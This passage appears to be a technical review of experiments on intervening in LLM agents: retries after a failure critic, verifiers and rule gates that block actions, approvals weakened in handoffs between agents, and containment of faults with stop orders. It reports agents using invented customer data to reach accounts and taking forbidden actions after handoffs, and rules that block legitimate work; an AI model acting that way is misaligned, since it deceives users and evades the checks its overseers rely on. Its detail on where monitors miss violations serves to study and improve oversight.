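| On a random 50% of steps | 41.7 |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0 |
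| Only after step 5 | 53.0 |
| When the critic predicts failure above 0.6 | 51.0 |
| When the critic predicts failure above 0.7 | 54.0 |

The critic at its usual threshold beat random timing at the same frequency by 2 points. This difference is too small to interpret, because the same critic and threshold scored 54.7% in the main experiment. However, success fell as random interruptions became more frequent, which suggests that much of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all.

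A perfect critic would intervene only on runs that were going to fail, so it would cause no disruptions (d = 0) and the gain would be p·r. Better prediction alone could not raise success by more than p·r with this kind of retry. Vasudev and colleagues used the recoveries they observed on HotPotQA to estimate this ceiling at 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1.

They compared this with letting the agent finish the task twice and always choosing the better result. The gains were larger, at 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively, but these are also upper limits, because always choosing the better result requires knowing which answer is right. A language model that judged the answers alone picked the right one only 51.7% of the time. Two full runs also take about twice as much computation as one, whereas a retry repeats only part of a run.

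### Recoveries and disruptions without any intervention

Agents often fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, so comparing two baseline runs of the same tasks would also show "recoveries" and "disruptions" without any intervention. Matching the random seeds of the two runs only partly prevents this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that coding agents diverged even when set to always pick the most likely next token. In one pair of such runs, the first 93 tokens were identical, the wording then differed slightly, and only one run solved the task.

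Suppose an agent always solves 50 of 100 tasks, never solves 30, and solves the remaining 20 half the time. On average, 60 tasks succeed in each run. In a second run with no interventions, about 5 of the uncertain tasks go from failure to success and about 5 go from success to failure. A team that mistook the second run for a treated one would report r as 5 out of 40 (12.5%) and d as 5 out of 60 (8.3%). The break-even rate would be 40%, which equals the baseline failure rate, as expected for a treatment that does nothing.

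Both r and d include this background variation, so running more tasks would not bring them closer to zero. Measuring the variation requires repeating the baseline. If r₀ and d₀ are the rates between two baseline runs, the excess rates r − r₀ and d − d₀ indicate how much the interventions changed outcomes beyond the background variation.

The net change doesn't have this bias, because the expected numbers of recoveries and disruptions between two baseline runs are equal and cancel out. They rarely cancel exactly in a small sample, but the remaining error is random and shrinks with more tasks and repetitions. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran web agents three times. On a set of shopping tasks, one agent's success rate averaged 38.5% with a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, even though nearly a fifth of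 the tasks had mixed outcomes. The agent solved 46.5% of all the tasks at least once and only 27.8% every time.

Vasudev and colleagues don't report recoveries and disruptions between baseline runs, but their best-of-two figures allow an estimate. Always picking the better of two runs improves on the first run only where the first fails and the second succeeds. If both were ordinary baseline runs, the gain is the number of recoveries to expect from repetition alone. The table compares this number with the effect of undo and retry on HotPotQA, per 100 tasks. Disruptions are recoveries minus the net change, using the rescaled critic.

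| Model | Recoveries with retries | Disruptions with retries | Expected each way from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 | about 30 | 11.0 |

For Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7, the experiment produced no more recoveries or disruptions than might appear between two baseline runs. The retries may still have had an effect, because outcomes may have changed for different tasks and matched seeds may have suppressed some of the ordinary variation. But r and d for these models can't be read as the effects of intervening. MiniMax-M2.1 had almost three times as many disruptions as rerunning the baseline would explain.

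The amount of background variation also depends on the agent and the tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every attempt at a task has the same outcome and 0 if attempts at the same task agree no more than attempts at different tasks. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across their four combinations of model and agent software. At a 50% success rate, those values imply that 4.5% to 7% of tasks would change from failure to success on a plain rerun, and as many would change from success to failure. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), whose benchmarks included GAIA, also found that stability varied with task difficulty and model capability. A team therefore can't rely on values of r₀ and d₀ measured on someone else's agent.

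Measuring even the net change takes more repeated runs than most experiments allow. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, and the gap between an agent's best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. With the typical variation they observed, a team would need about 9 full runs of each version to detect a 2-point change reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point change.

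### Restarting with the earlier work

A retry can also replace the whole attempt. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that fix reported software faults. A small monitor stopped runs that seemed likely to fail, and the same model then started again from the original code, without the earlier conversation. In a cold restart, the new run had no trace of the first attempt. In RestartSmart, it could inspect and apply the stopped run's edits, with a warning that they might be wrong.

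The results below are for Qwen3.6-27B on 500 runs, with a monitor set to stop up to 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Wang and colleagues report.

| | Recoveries, of 114 failing runs stopped | Disruptions, of 80 successful runs stopped | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | – | 66.6% |
| Cold restart | 23 | 22 | 66.8% |
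| Restart with edits | 33 | 7 | 71.8% |

The cold restart is in effect a plain rerun of the stopped tasks, and it produced nearly equal numbers of recoveries and disruptions. Keeping the edits led to ten more recoveries and an even larger drop in disruptions, from 22 to 7. When the monitor stopped a run that was on course to succeed, the new run could usually pick up the correct edits. False alarms therefore did much less harm, although they were just as frequent.

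Wang and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.6 points for the gain over no intervention. This interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 500 runs as independent, although they are five attempts at each of 100 tasks. The advantage over a cold restart was clear only for this model. For the two other models tested, restarts with edits did better than cold restarts by 1.2 to 2.2 points, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model alone.

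The two kinds of restart differed in timing as well as in what they kept. RestartSmart let the stopped run continue until its next edits had settled. Without this delay, it lost 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs instead of 8.8%. RestartSmart also used 43.8% more tokens than no intervention, while the cold restart used 18.2% more. Some of RestartSmart's gain may therefore come from extra work by the first run.

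Wang and colleagues passed on the edits but not the conversation because they found that summaries of the first attempt tended to lock the new run into the same faulty reasoning. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured a related effect in very small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Including a failed action and its error message in the context raised the probability of repeating that action, relative to three alternatives, from 0.06 to 0.54. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had led to the failure. Replacing the action with a description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of the effect. Larger models may be less prone to this, but a retry still needs something to make it different from the first attempt.

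Keeping an agent's earlier work doesn't always raise its success rate. *PAUSE* (2026) gave a coding agent new repair plans for 223 tasks it had failed. The agent solved 79 of them when it kept its earlier investigation and resumed from a point before its first edit, and 81 when it started over with the same plans. Starting over took twice as many model calls, so keeping the investigation saved computation. The comparison included only failed runs, so it doesn't measure disruptions.

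Discarded work matters more when a task has a fixed budget. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated cold restarts by combining recorded runs. With a limit of 75,000 tokens per task, stopping a run at 20,000 leaves 55,000 for its replacement. One agent solved 28.7% of tasks when every run continued, but only 20.7% when the half with the lowest predicted chance of success were restarted, which also used slightly more tokens. Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 settings they tried, and seven of the other eight were ties.

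Warnings also gave mixed results in Wang and colleagues' tests. With advice from a stronger model, the success rate of their weakest agent rose from 48.2% to 52.4%, while that of Qwen3.6-27B fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. Neither change was statistically significant.

### From one agent to a pipeline

The same accounting applies to pipelines. A team can run the tax program pipeline with and without checks, sort the pairs of runs by whether the user received a correct program, and compute p, r and d for the whole policy.

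The measured values of r and d do not carry over to pipelines where a different agent continues the task. In these experiments, the agent that received the correction also continued the task, and some of the harm came from its reaction, such as abandoning a correct answer. A coder agent that receives retried notes has seen neither the warning nor the first version, so it may work from them as confidently as it would have from the originals. But it can't tell when the new notes omit an exemption that the originals contained, whereas a single agent might still have the earlier search results in its context.

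Retrying the researcher's notes also changes what the coder and the tester work from, so some tasks will change outcome even if the new notes are just as good. The experiment therefore needs a repeated baseline of the whole pipeline, not just of the researcher.

RestartSmart suggests that when a check rejects the notes, a pipeline should keep the coder's partial program and offer it to the coder as unverified work. But its experiment covered an agent reusing edits for an unchanged task. If the retried notes contain different tax rates, part of the old program is now wrong, and the coder has to find that part. None of these experiments measured how well agents find such errors, or how the wait affects other agents.

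## Experiments on blocking actions before they run

The critic in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments predicted whether a task would fail. Safety checks more often test whether an action breaks a rule, and an agent can break a rule and still complete its task. Experiments on blocking therefore have to record both whether the task succeeded and whether the agent broke any rules. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) recorded both for simulated customer service.

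### The block-and-revise loop

Their agent works in turns. In each turn, a planner picks the next step, such as confirming the customer's identity. An actor turns that step into a message or a tool call, such as one that cancels an order. A verifier then approves the action or rejects it with a reason. A rejected action doesn't run, and the actor uses the reason to try again, with up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejects the third attempt, the system accepts it anyway so that the conversation can continue.

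One language model plays all three roles, so the system is a single agent with a check on every step. Sah and colleagues compared three versions. In the baseline, the model acts without a planner or verifier. In Triad, the verifier applies general standards of correctness, and in Triad-Safety it also has the company's policy rules.

The tasks came from τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service, with written policies and a second language model acting as the customer. A task succeeds if the final database matches the expected one. The agents ran on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B (20 billion parameters) and GLM-4-9B (9 billion). Each combination of model and version ran 165 tasks three times, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

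### Safe and unsafe success

Sah and colleagues split the success rate in two:

- Success rate (SR): the share of all runs that complete the task.
- Safe success rate (SSR): the share of all runs that complete the task without any violation.
- Unsafe success rate (USR): the difference, SR − SSR.

Violations include changing records before confirming the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's consent, and using invented data. In one baseline run, which counts as an unsafe success, the customer was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, got into an account, and completed the task.

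A verifier's block rate, the share of forbidden actions it blocks, is a poor measure of safe success. Suppose each of 100 runs proposes one forbidden action, the verifier blocks 94 of them, and a fifth of the blocked runs then complete the task properly. Only about 19 runs succeed safely. If none of the blocked runs finished, the block rate would still be 94%, but no run would succeed safely. If each run proposed five forbidden actions and the verifier had an independent 94% chance of blocking each one, only 73% of runs would have no violation.

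The loop also inflates the block rate. Three rejections in a row count as three interceptions, even though the last proposal then runs.

### What the checks changed

The highest interception rate was 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where safe success was at most 0.6%. The table gives the success and safe success percentages for every setting.

| Model and tasks | Baseline | Triad | Triad-Safety |
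|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

Overall success barely changed, and the largest drop, 3.4 points, is within measurement uncertainty. Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without any checks, so it could hardly fall, and the checks never lowered it. These checks therefore rarely produced safe success, and the experiment doesn't show that blocking makes tasks safer but less successful.

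The high interception rate probably leaves out the most common violation, invented data, which an auditing script found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. The verifier was instructed always to approve tools that search for a customer, and the agent used this kind of tool to look up John Doe. Sah and colleagues count only three safety rejections in this setting.

Automatic acceptance had little effect. Only 28 episodes reached three rejections in one turn, and treating those episodes as failures would have changed only one outcome.

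### The token cost of checking every step

Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. Tokens rose faster because each call rereads a history that now includes plans and rejections. The most expensive runs cost far more than the typical one, as these figures for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks show:

| Tokens per run | Baseline | Triad |
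|---|---|---|
| Median | 42,700 | 81,100 |
| Mean | 58,300 | 130,200 |
| 95th percentile | 129,000 | 355,000 |

Most of the extra calls did not come from blocking actions. The planner and verifier run every turn, whether or not the verifier rejects anything. There were 2,414 sequences of rejections in 1,980 episodes, and over 95% of them consisted of a single rejection. If each rejection leads to one more call by the actor and one by the verifier, rejections account for about 2.5 of the roughly 12 extra calls per episode. The rest are for planning and for checking acceptable actions. No version had a planner without a verifier, so the experiment can't separate these two sources of extra calls.

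Unusually long runs matter more in a pipeline. If three subagents each have an independent 5% chance of such a run, their manager has to wait for at least one in 14% of tasks.

### Rejections and errors in the same run

Sah and colleagues also sorted the 1,980 episodes that had a verifier by what went wrong. One category was environment errors, which are tool calls that fail, for example because they are badly formatted.

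| Episode | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither a rejection nor an error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Environment error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

A rejection alone is associated with a 2.6-point drop in the success rate, and an error alone with an 8.2-point drop. If these losses added up, episodes with both would succeed 10.5% of the time. The actual rate is 2.8 points lower, and Sah and colleagues conclude that the two problems compound each other. This would be interference, because a rejection would lower the success rate more in runs that also had an error.

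The 2.8-point gap is too small to support that conclusion. Both problems occurred in 378 episodes, leaving 1,602 for the other three groups. Even if those 1,602 were split to give the most precise estimate, the gap's standard error would be about 3.2 points. Repeated runs of the same tasks aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The groups also aren't comparable, because nobody assigned rejections or errors to episodes at random. Hard tasks probably produce more of both, and so do long episodes, which give the agent more chances to go wrong. The figures also pool both models and both kinds of task. GLM-4-9B's retail episodes make up about a third of the total and succeed only about 5% of the time, so any group with a large share of them will have a low success rate, regardless of how rejections affect success.

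### Success after a block

Sah and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of episodes with an intervention that succeed, including unsafe successes. The recovery rate in the retry experiments counted only tasks that failed in a paired baseline run.

After a policy rejection, the more common kind, the success rate ranged from 6.0% to 26.2%. They interpret such figures as evidence that agents can't find a compliant alternative, although success across all episodes was similarly low. In each of the eight combinations of model, task type and verifier, success after a policy rejection was between 4.1 points lower and 0.6 points higher than overall success. For GLM-4-9B on retail tasks with the Triad verifier, it was 6.0% after a policy rejection and 5.5% overall.

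The low success rate after a block is therefore mostly due to the agents' low success rate overall. We can't infer the block's effect from it, because this group includes only episodes in which the verifier rejected an action.

### Fixed rules and stronger models

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They found no independent replication of these results and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. They summarise the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", although safe success with the policy rules matched or exceeded the baseline in all four settings.

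Newer experiments on stronger models have mostly replaced the verifier with fixed rules, and some found that blocking raises success. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used gates, small programs that read the database and reject forbidden changes. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, four gates raised GPT-5.2's success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, and they did not repeat that test. With the weaker gpt-4o-mini, a 12.4-point gain reappeared in a second set of runs.

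Success rose because the airline tools carry out any well-formed request. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so the task fails. Blocking the cancellation can't harm a run that was about to fail, and it may let the agent recover. On the 18 tasks where a gate rejected something, GPT-5.2's success rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. On the other 32, it fell slightly, from 76.9% to 74.4%. The retail tools already reject many forbidden requests. In a small test there, gates lowered gpt-4o-mini's success from 62.5% to 57.8%, but the difference could be noise, and a programming error made the gates reject some corrected requests.

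The gates varied greatly in quality. In an audit, all 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were correct, but only 2 of 42 by the baggage gate were. Even correct blocks didn't always help. On one task, gpt-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) generated such rules automatically from written policies. On airline tasks, safe success rose from 32.4% to 47.6% with a 26-billion-parameter model and from 18.4% to 46.8% with Llama-3.3-70B. On retail tasks, it rose from 41.0% to 47.8% if the policy requires the customer to confirm each change separately. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the gain shrinks to 0.7 points, because many baseline runs no longer count as violations.

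Much of Llama's gain came from making fewer changes to the database. With the rules on, it made only 28 changes in 250 runs, yet 117 runs succeeded, so at least 89 of those successes (76%) came from runs in which the agent changed nothing. Changing nothing is correct when a customer asks for something the policy forbids, but a pipeline that has to produce a tax program fails if its coder writes nothing.

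Yu, Kim and Choi also came closest to repeating the earlier experiment when they had a language model check each proposed change against the policy. Average success was about the same as with fixed rules (47.2% versus 47.6%), but runs took 74% longer. With a local model as the verifier, the chance that all five attempts at a task succeeded fell from 38% to 16%. The quality of the verifier may therefore explain part of the poor results with small models.

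Fixed rules can also block a lot of legitimate work. On ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, another benchmark, the generated rules lowered success by between 5 and 76 points, depending on the domain. Many of the rules rejected actions on targets the user hadn't named, such as a payee the agent found in a bill. Such rules could be especially disruptive in a pipeline, where downstream agents routinely act on information other agents found.

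Measuring only the share of requests fulfilled can lead a team to reject an intervention that increases the share completed both usefully and safely. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested an external policy layer that blocks requests and removes protected data from the replies. In 3,621 trials with four models, the layer reduced the share of requests fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. In a paired analysis that weighted groups of tasks equally, the share completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points.

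Some of the lost success is unavoidable. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested current coding agents under strict security policies and found seven tasks with no permitted solution. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points on the full set of tasks. On a reduced set, it fell by between 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 and 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. Comparisons of intervention policies should report impossible tasks separately, since no agent could complete them within the policy.

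Replacing a forbidden action may reduce usefulness less than rejecting it. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a permitted action instead. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Checking only some steps

If checking every step uses most of the tokens, checking fewer steps should save most of them. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *SWE-VERIFIER*, aiming to improve performance rather than safety. A small model scores each proposed action. If the score is low, the agent generates alternatives, and the small model picks the best one before anything runs.

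| Agent and steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, none | 75.47% | 1.00 |
| 3.43% of steps, small model | 77.20% | 1.09 |
| Every step, small model | 76.40% | 2.26 |
| Every step, agent's own model | 75.27% | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, none | 72.60% | 1.00 |
| 3.59% of steps, small model | 74.27% | 1.13 |
| Every step, small model | 72.53% | 2.03 |
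| Every step, agent's own model | 72.67% | 3.99 |

The savings are much clearer than the gains in success, which are under 2 points and not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Zou and colleagues also chose the threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 on 202 of the 500 test tasks, which may inflate that result. They used a common threshold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash without tuning it separately. The costs exclude running the small model, which scores the first proposal at every step.

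Their cost formula can be simplified to

relative cost = (1 − z)(1 + kc)

Here c is the share of steps at which the agent generates and compares alternatives, k is the added cost of doing so relative to the cost of an ordinary step, and z is the fraction by which better choices shorten the run. At the prices in their example, k is about 0.72 if the small model is free and 1.92 if the agent's own model does the checking. Checking every step with the free model would pay for itself only if runs became 42% shorter, but the largest reductions they observed were 17% and 19%. Checking 5% of steps would pay for itself if runs became about 3% shorter.

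Which steps are checked matters as well as how many. In single runs with MiniMax-M2.7, the solve rate was 76.6% when only the closing phase of each task was checked (4% of steps) and 75.0% when every fifth step was checked (21% of steps).

A safety check also has to account for how much harm a mistake would do. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act on stored information that may be out of date. Their system, AMV-Guard, checks a stored fact only if the result could change what the agent does and the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the check.

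Suppose there is a 10% chance that the researcher's stored tax rate is out of date. Refusing to use it loses 10 units, and a perfectly reliable check loses 0.5. Checking first, and refusing only if the rate is wrong, loses 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 units on average. Using the rate unchecked loses, on average, 0.1 times the loss from a wrong rate, so the check is worthwhile only if a wrong rate loses more than 15 units. The loss may be smaller than that in a practice run but larger if the mistake overcharges real customers. In a pipeline, the loss should include the work of every downstream agent that would have to start again.

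On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of simulated tool use, AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than a version that did not revise its plan after each result. Neither version let through any harmful actions in the cases the system could judge, and task success was slightly higher with AMV-Guard (73.9% against 72.3%).

The results on AppWorld, a second benchmark, were less favourable. The researchers carried over only the part of the system that decides when to check.

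| Checks on AppWorld | Task success | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 18.95% | 0 |
| Selective (AMV-Guard) | 28.0% | 7.89% | 2.09 |
| Everything | 11.0% | 6.32% | 5.60 |

Selective checking prevented more than half of the harmful actions but lowered success by 7.5 points. Checking everything prevented only slightly more harm and lowered success by another 17 points. The estimates are imprecise because they come from 100 tasks, each run once with current and once with outdated information, but the drop in success from checking everything is large.

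## Experiments on faults and stop orders that cross between agents

In a pipeline, an agent usually works from another agent's account of the evidence rather than the evidence itself. The coder in the tax program example reads the researcher's notes but not the tax authority's web pages. If a check withholds part of the notes until someone approves it, the coder learns of the restriction only if another agent passes it on. Experiments with several agents have tested whether such restrictions still hold after one agent hands work to another. They have also measured how much sound work is destroyed by a stop order, or containment order, which is an instruction to pause an agent, hold its output or withdraw one of its permissions after a fault is found.

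### Limits that no single agent breaks

Suppose a customer complains to a support agent, a billing agent and a retention agent in turn, and each pays $40 in compensation. Each payment would pass a check on that agent's own limit, but the total of $120 exceeds the company's cap of $100 per customer. Blocking any one payment brings the total down to $80. Blocking a second is another case of interference, because it prevents no violation and deprives the customer of $40.

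Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated company workflows to study failures of this kind. In the compensation workflow, five service agents handle successive contacts with a customer, a finance agent reviews requests above the local limits, and a program compares the payment ledger with the cap. The researchers recorded separately whether a failure occurred, whether a later step stopped it, whether it reached the final decision, and whether the agents completed the legitimate task.

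These distinctions help a team decide where to intervene. If the finance agent already catches most overpayments, an extra check on the support agent adds delay and prevents little harm, even if it catches many errors.

### Required approvals that lose their force

A restriction can also remain in the text that agents pass on but no longer stop anyone. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send a document summary to a vendor before a deadline. A reviewer notes that the required security approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that can follow later. The next agent acknowledges the gap and tries to send the summary.

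Their main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In each, a reviewer with access to the full policy correctly identified a missing approval or similar obstacle. A model then wrote a handoff in a prescribed style, and an executor agent chose an action from a fixed list without seeing the full policy. These are some of the results:

| What happened to the restriction in the handoff | Weakened or lost | Executor chose a forbidden action |
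|---|---|---|
| Passed on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, with fixed fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated summarising damaged the most handoffs, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. Measuring only the executor's actions would miss the damage in the second row, where the executor happened to choose safely every time.

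Sun and colleagues then compared repairing the handoff with adding a check at the point of action. They took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and ran each with two executors. Without any intervention, the executors chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full description of the obstacle reduced this to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6% but left the handoff unchanged. In a pipeline that branches, repairing the researcher's notes would help both the coder and the tester, whereas a check on the coder's actions would leave the tester with the same faulty notes.

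An explicit stop label prevented more forbidden actions than an explanation did. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only a label that marked the obstacle as a reason to stop cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing requirement cut it to 73.4%.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary agents weaken restrictions, because the researchers chose the styles of handoff. The researchers also instructed the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats, which contributed to these rates. Because every task had a real obstacle, an executor that always refused would have scored perfectly. Measuring false alarms would require similar tasks in which someone has granted the approval. Sun and colleagues suggest adding cases in which the restriction should change.

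### Teams that check less than a single agent

Splitting a task can also leave no agent responsible for checking the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager agent and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test set at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients, including the missed case, at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

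With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases that the team's programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another.

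The teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harmful results less often and tried to fix them less often. Requiring a separate agent, another coder or the manager to approve each coder's part did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, who was a coder responsible for the finished system and free to change any part of it.

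The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that increase remains after a regression accounts for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team (points) | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
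|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The lead's effect mostly disappears in the last column, while the document's effect hardly changes. The document apparently made the agents more cautious without making them test more. This evidence is only correlational, because nobody assigned the three behaviours at random. The model that identified them in the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

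Combining the two measures gained 31.8 points, less than the 41.6 points their separate gains of 15.2 and 26.4 add up to. Part of the shortfall may arise because no program can catch more than 100% of cases, and the estimates are uncertain.

The safety gains also raised costs. Closing Mythos Preview's 59-point gap means treating about 17 more sepsis patients per hundred patients, which adds about $580 to the average cost even if the program treats no one else unnecessarily. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their target, but a hospital would have to decide how to weigh safety against cost. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family.

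### How far a fault has travelled when the alert arrives

When no one catches a fault early, a stop order has to cover every agent that has used the faulty output. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted a single error in the first stage of pipelines with three to seven stages, over 750 runs. Errors that were not obvious to the agents corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in the three-stage pipelines and 4.67 in the seven-stage ones. Errors in tool calls did not spread, because the agents noticed them and did the calculation without the tool. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026), which used mostly older models, found that contamination rose from 40% to 75% along a four-stage pipeline.

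Once a fault has spread to other agents, stopping only the agent that made the error is too late. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) examined seven workflows with seven agents each. When the alert came late, the fault had typically already reached five tasks, about half of those it would eventually reach. Most of the resulting harm was still preventable, but only 1 of 76 preventable outside actions was already waiting to run. Other agents were going to request the rest later, so cancelling queued actions would have achieved almost nothing.

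### Recording who read what

AIRLOCK handles faults and stop orders that cross between agents by keeping a record of which agent read which output. A program on each machine carries all messages, files and requests for outside actions, and logs them in order. The agents don't have the passwords they would need to act without it, so the record doesn't depend on what they report.

When an alert identifies a faulty output, AIRLOCK follows the record forward and marks every agent that read the output, everything those agents then produced, and the agents that read that. The order of events matters, so if the researcher replaces correct notes with wrong ones at 10:05, a coder who read the notes at 10:00 is unaffected. A branch that never used the notes is also unaffected.

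AIRLOCK then stops the affected work in one of two ways. Full quarantine pauses every affected agent and holds its outputs and pending actions. The optimised cut lets affected agents continue where possible and blocks only their routes to protected actions, such as operating a device or publishing a report. An operator decides in advance which actions to protect.

### Choosing the cheapest set of stops

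The optimised cut is a version of the minimum-cut problem. Picture the affected work at one end of a graph and the protected actions at the other, with arrows for every way that work could lead to an action. Each available stop removes some arrows and has a cost. The task is to find the cheapest set of stops that leaves no route between the two ends:

minimise ∑ c(a) over all stops a in C, such that no path leads from s to t in G without R(C)

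Here G is the graph of current work, s is the affected work, t is the protected actions, and C is the chosen set of stops. R(C) is the set of arrows that those stops remove in time, and c(a) is the estimated amount of healthy work lost because of stop a.

In the tax program example, suppose the notes are wrong and that both the coder and the manager could publish the program to an online shop. The costs below are in minutes of healthy work lost:

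| Stop | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pause the coder, who is also building an invoice template | 30 |
| Pause the manager, who is also supervising other work | 50 |
| Withdraw the coder's permission to publish | 1 |
| Withdraw the manager's permission to publish | 1 |
| Block all publishing to the shop | 5 |

Withdrawing both permissions is the solution with the lowest total cost, 2. Withdrawing only one would not prevent any harm, because the other agent could still publish. Blocking the shop would also work, but it would delay healthy updates from other teams.

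The lowest-cost solution can depend on timing, because AIRLOCK counts a stop only if it should take effect before the action it is meant to prevent. It allows 0.05 seconds for planning and, by default, 0.4 seconds for the order to take effect. If the order to withdraw the manager's permission would arrive too late but the shop can block publishing at once, the lowest-cost usable solution is the block, at a cost of 5.

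The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. It becomes easy when the stops for each agent are nested. For example, pausing an agent also holds all its outside actions, including those under any single permission. The solver took about 0.03 milliseconds on such cases.

Calculating the cut is faster than enforcing it across several machines. AIRLOCK therefore starts with extra temporary holds, waits until every machine has confirmed its orders and sent its log, then recalculates the cut and releases the holds it no longer needs. Confirmation typically took 0.18 seconds in the main tests. Zhan and colleagues prove that no affected action can reach a protected target after every machine has confirmed, provided that the alert names the true source and every action passes through the system.

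The formula adds up the estimated losses from separate stops, so it has the same weakness as a fixed penalty per intervention. The estimates were also poor. Across 172 runs, their rank correlation with the healthy work actually lost was only 0.13, partly because most runs lost nothing. They also assigned almost no loss to withdrawing a permission from an idle agent, even if the agent would soon need it. Including the agent's expected future work raised the correlation to 0.7 in a later calculation on the same runs. Poor estimates don't weaken the protection, but they can lead the solver to sacrifice more healthy work than necessary.

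### Kept work

Zhan and colleagues measure the loss using kept work, the share of healthy work at risk that survives without having to be redone. They weight each task by the computation it needs. Suppose four healthy tasks need 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes of computation, and a stop order ends the longest. Kept work is then 60%, and it stays at 60% even if the system later reruns that task and completes all the work.

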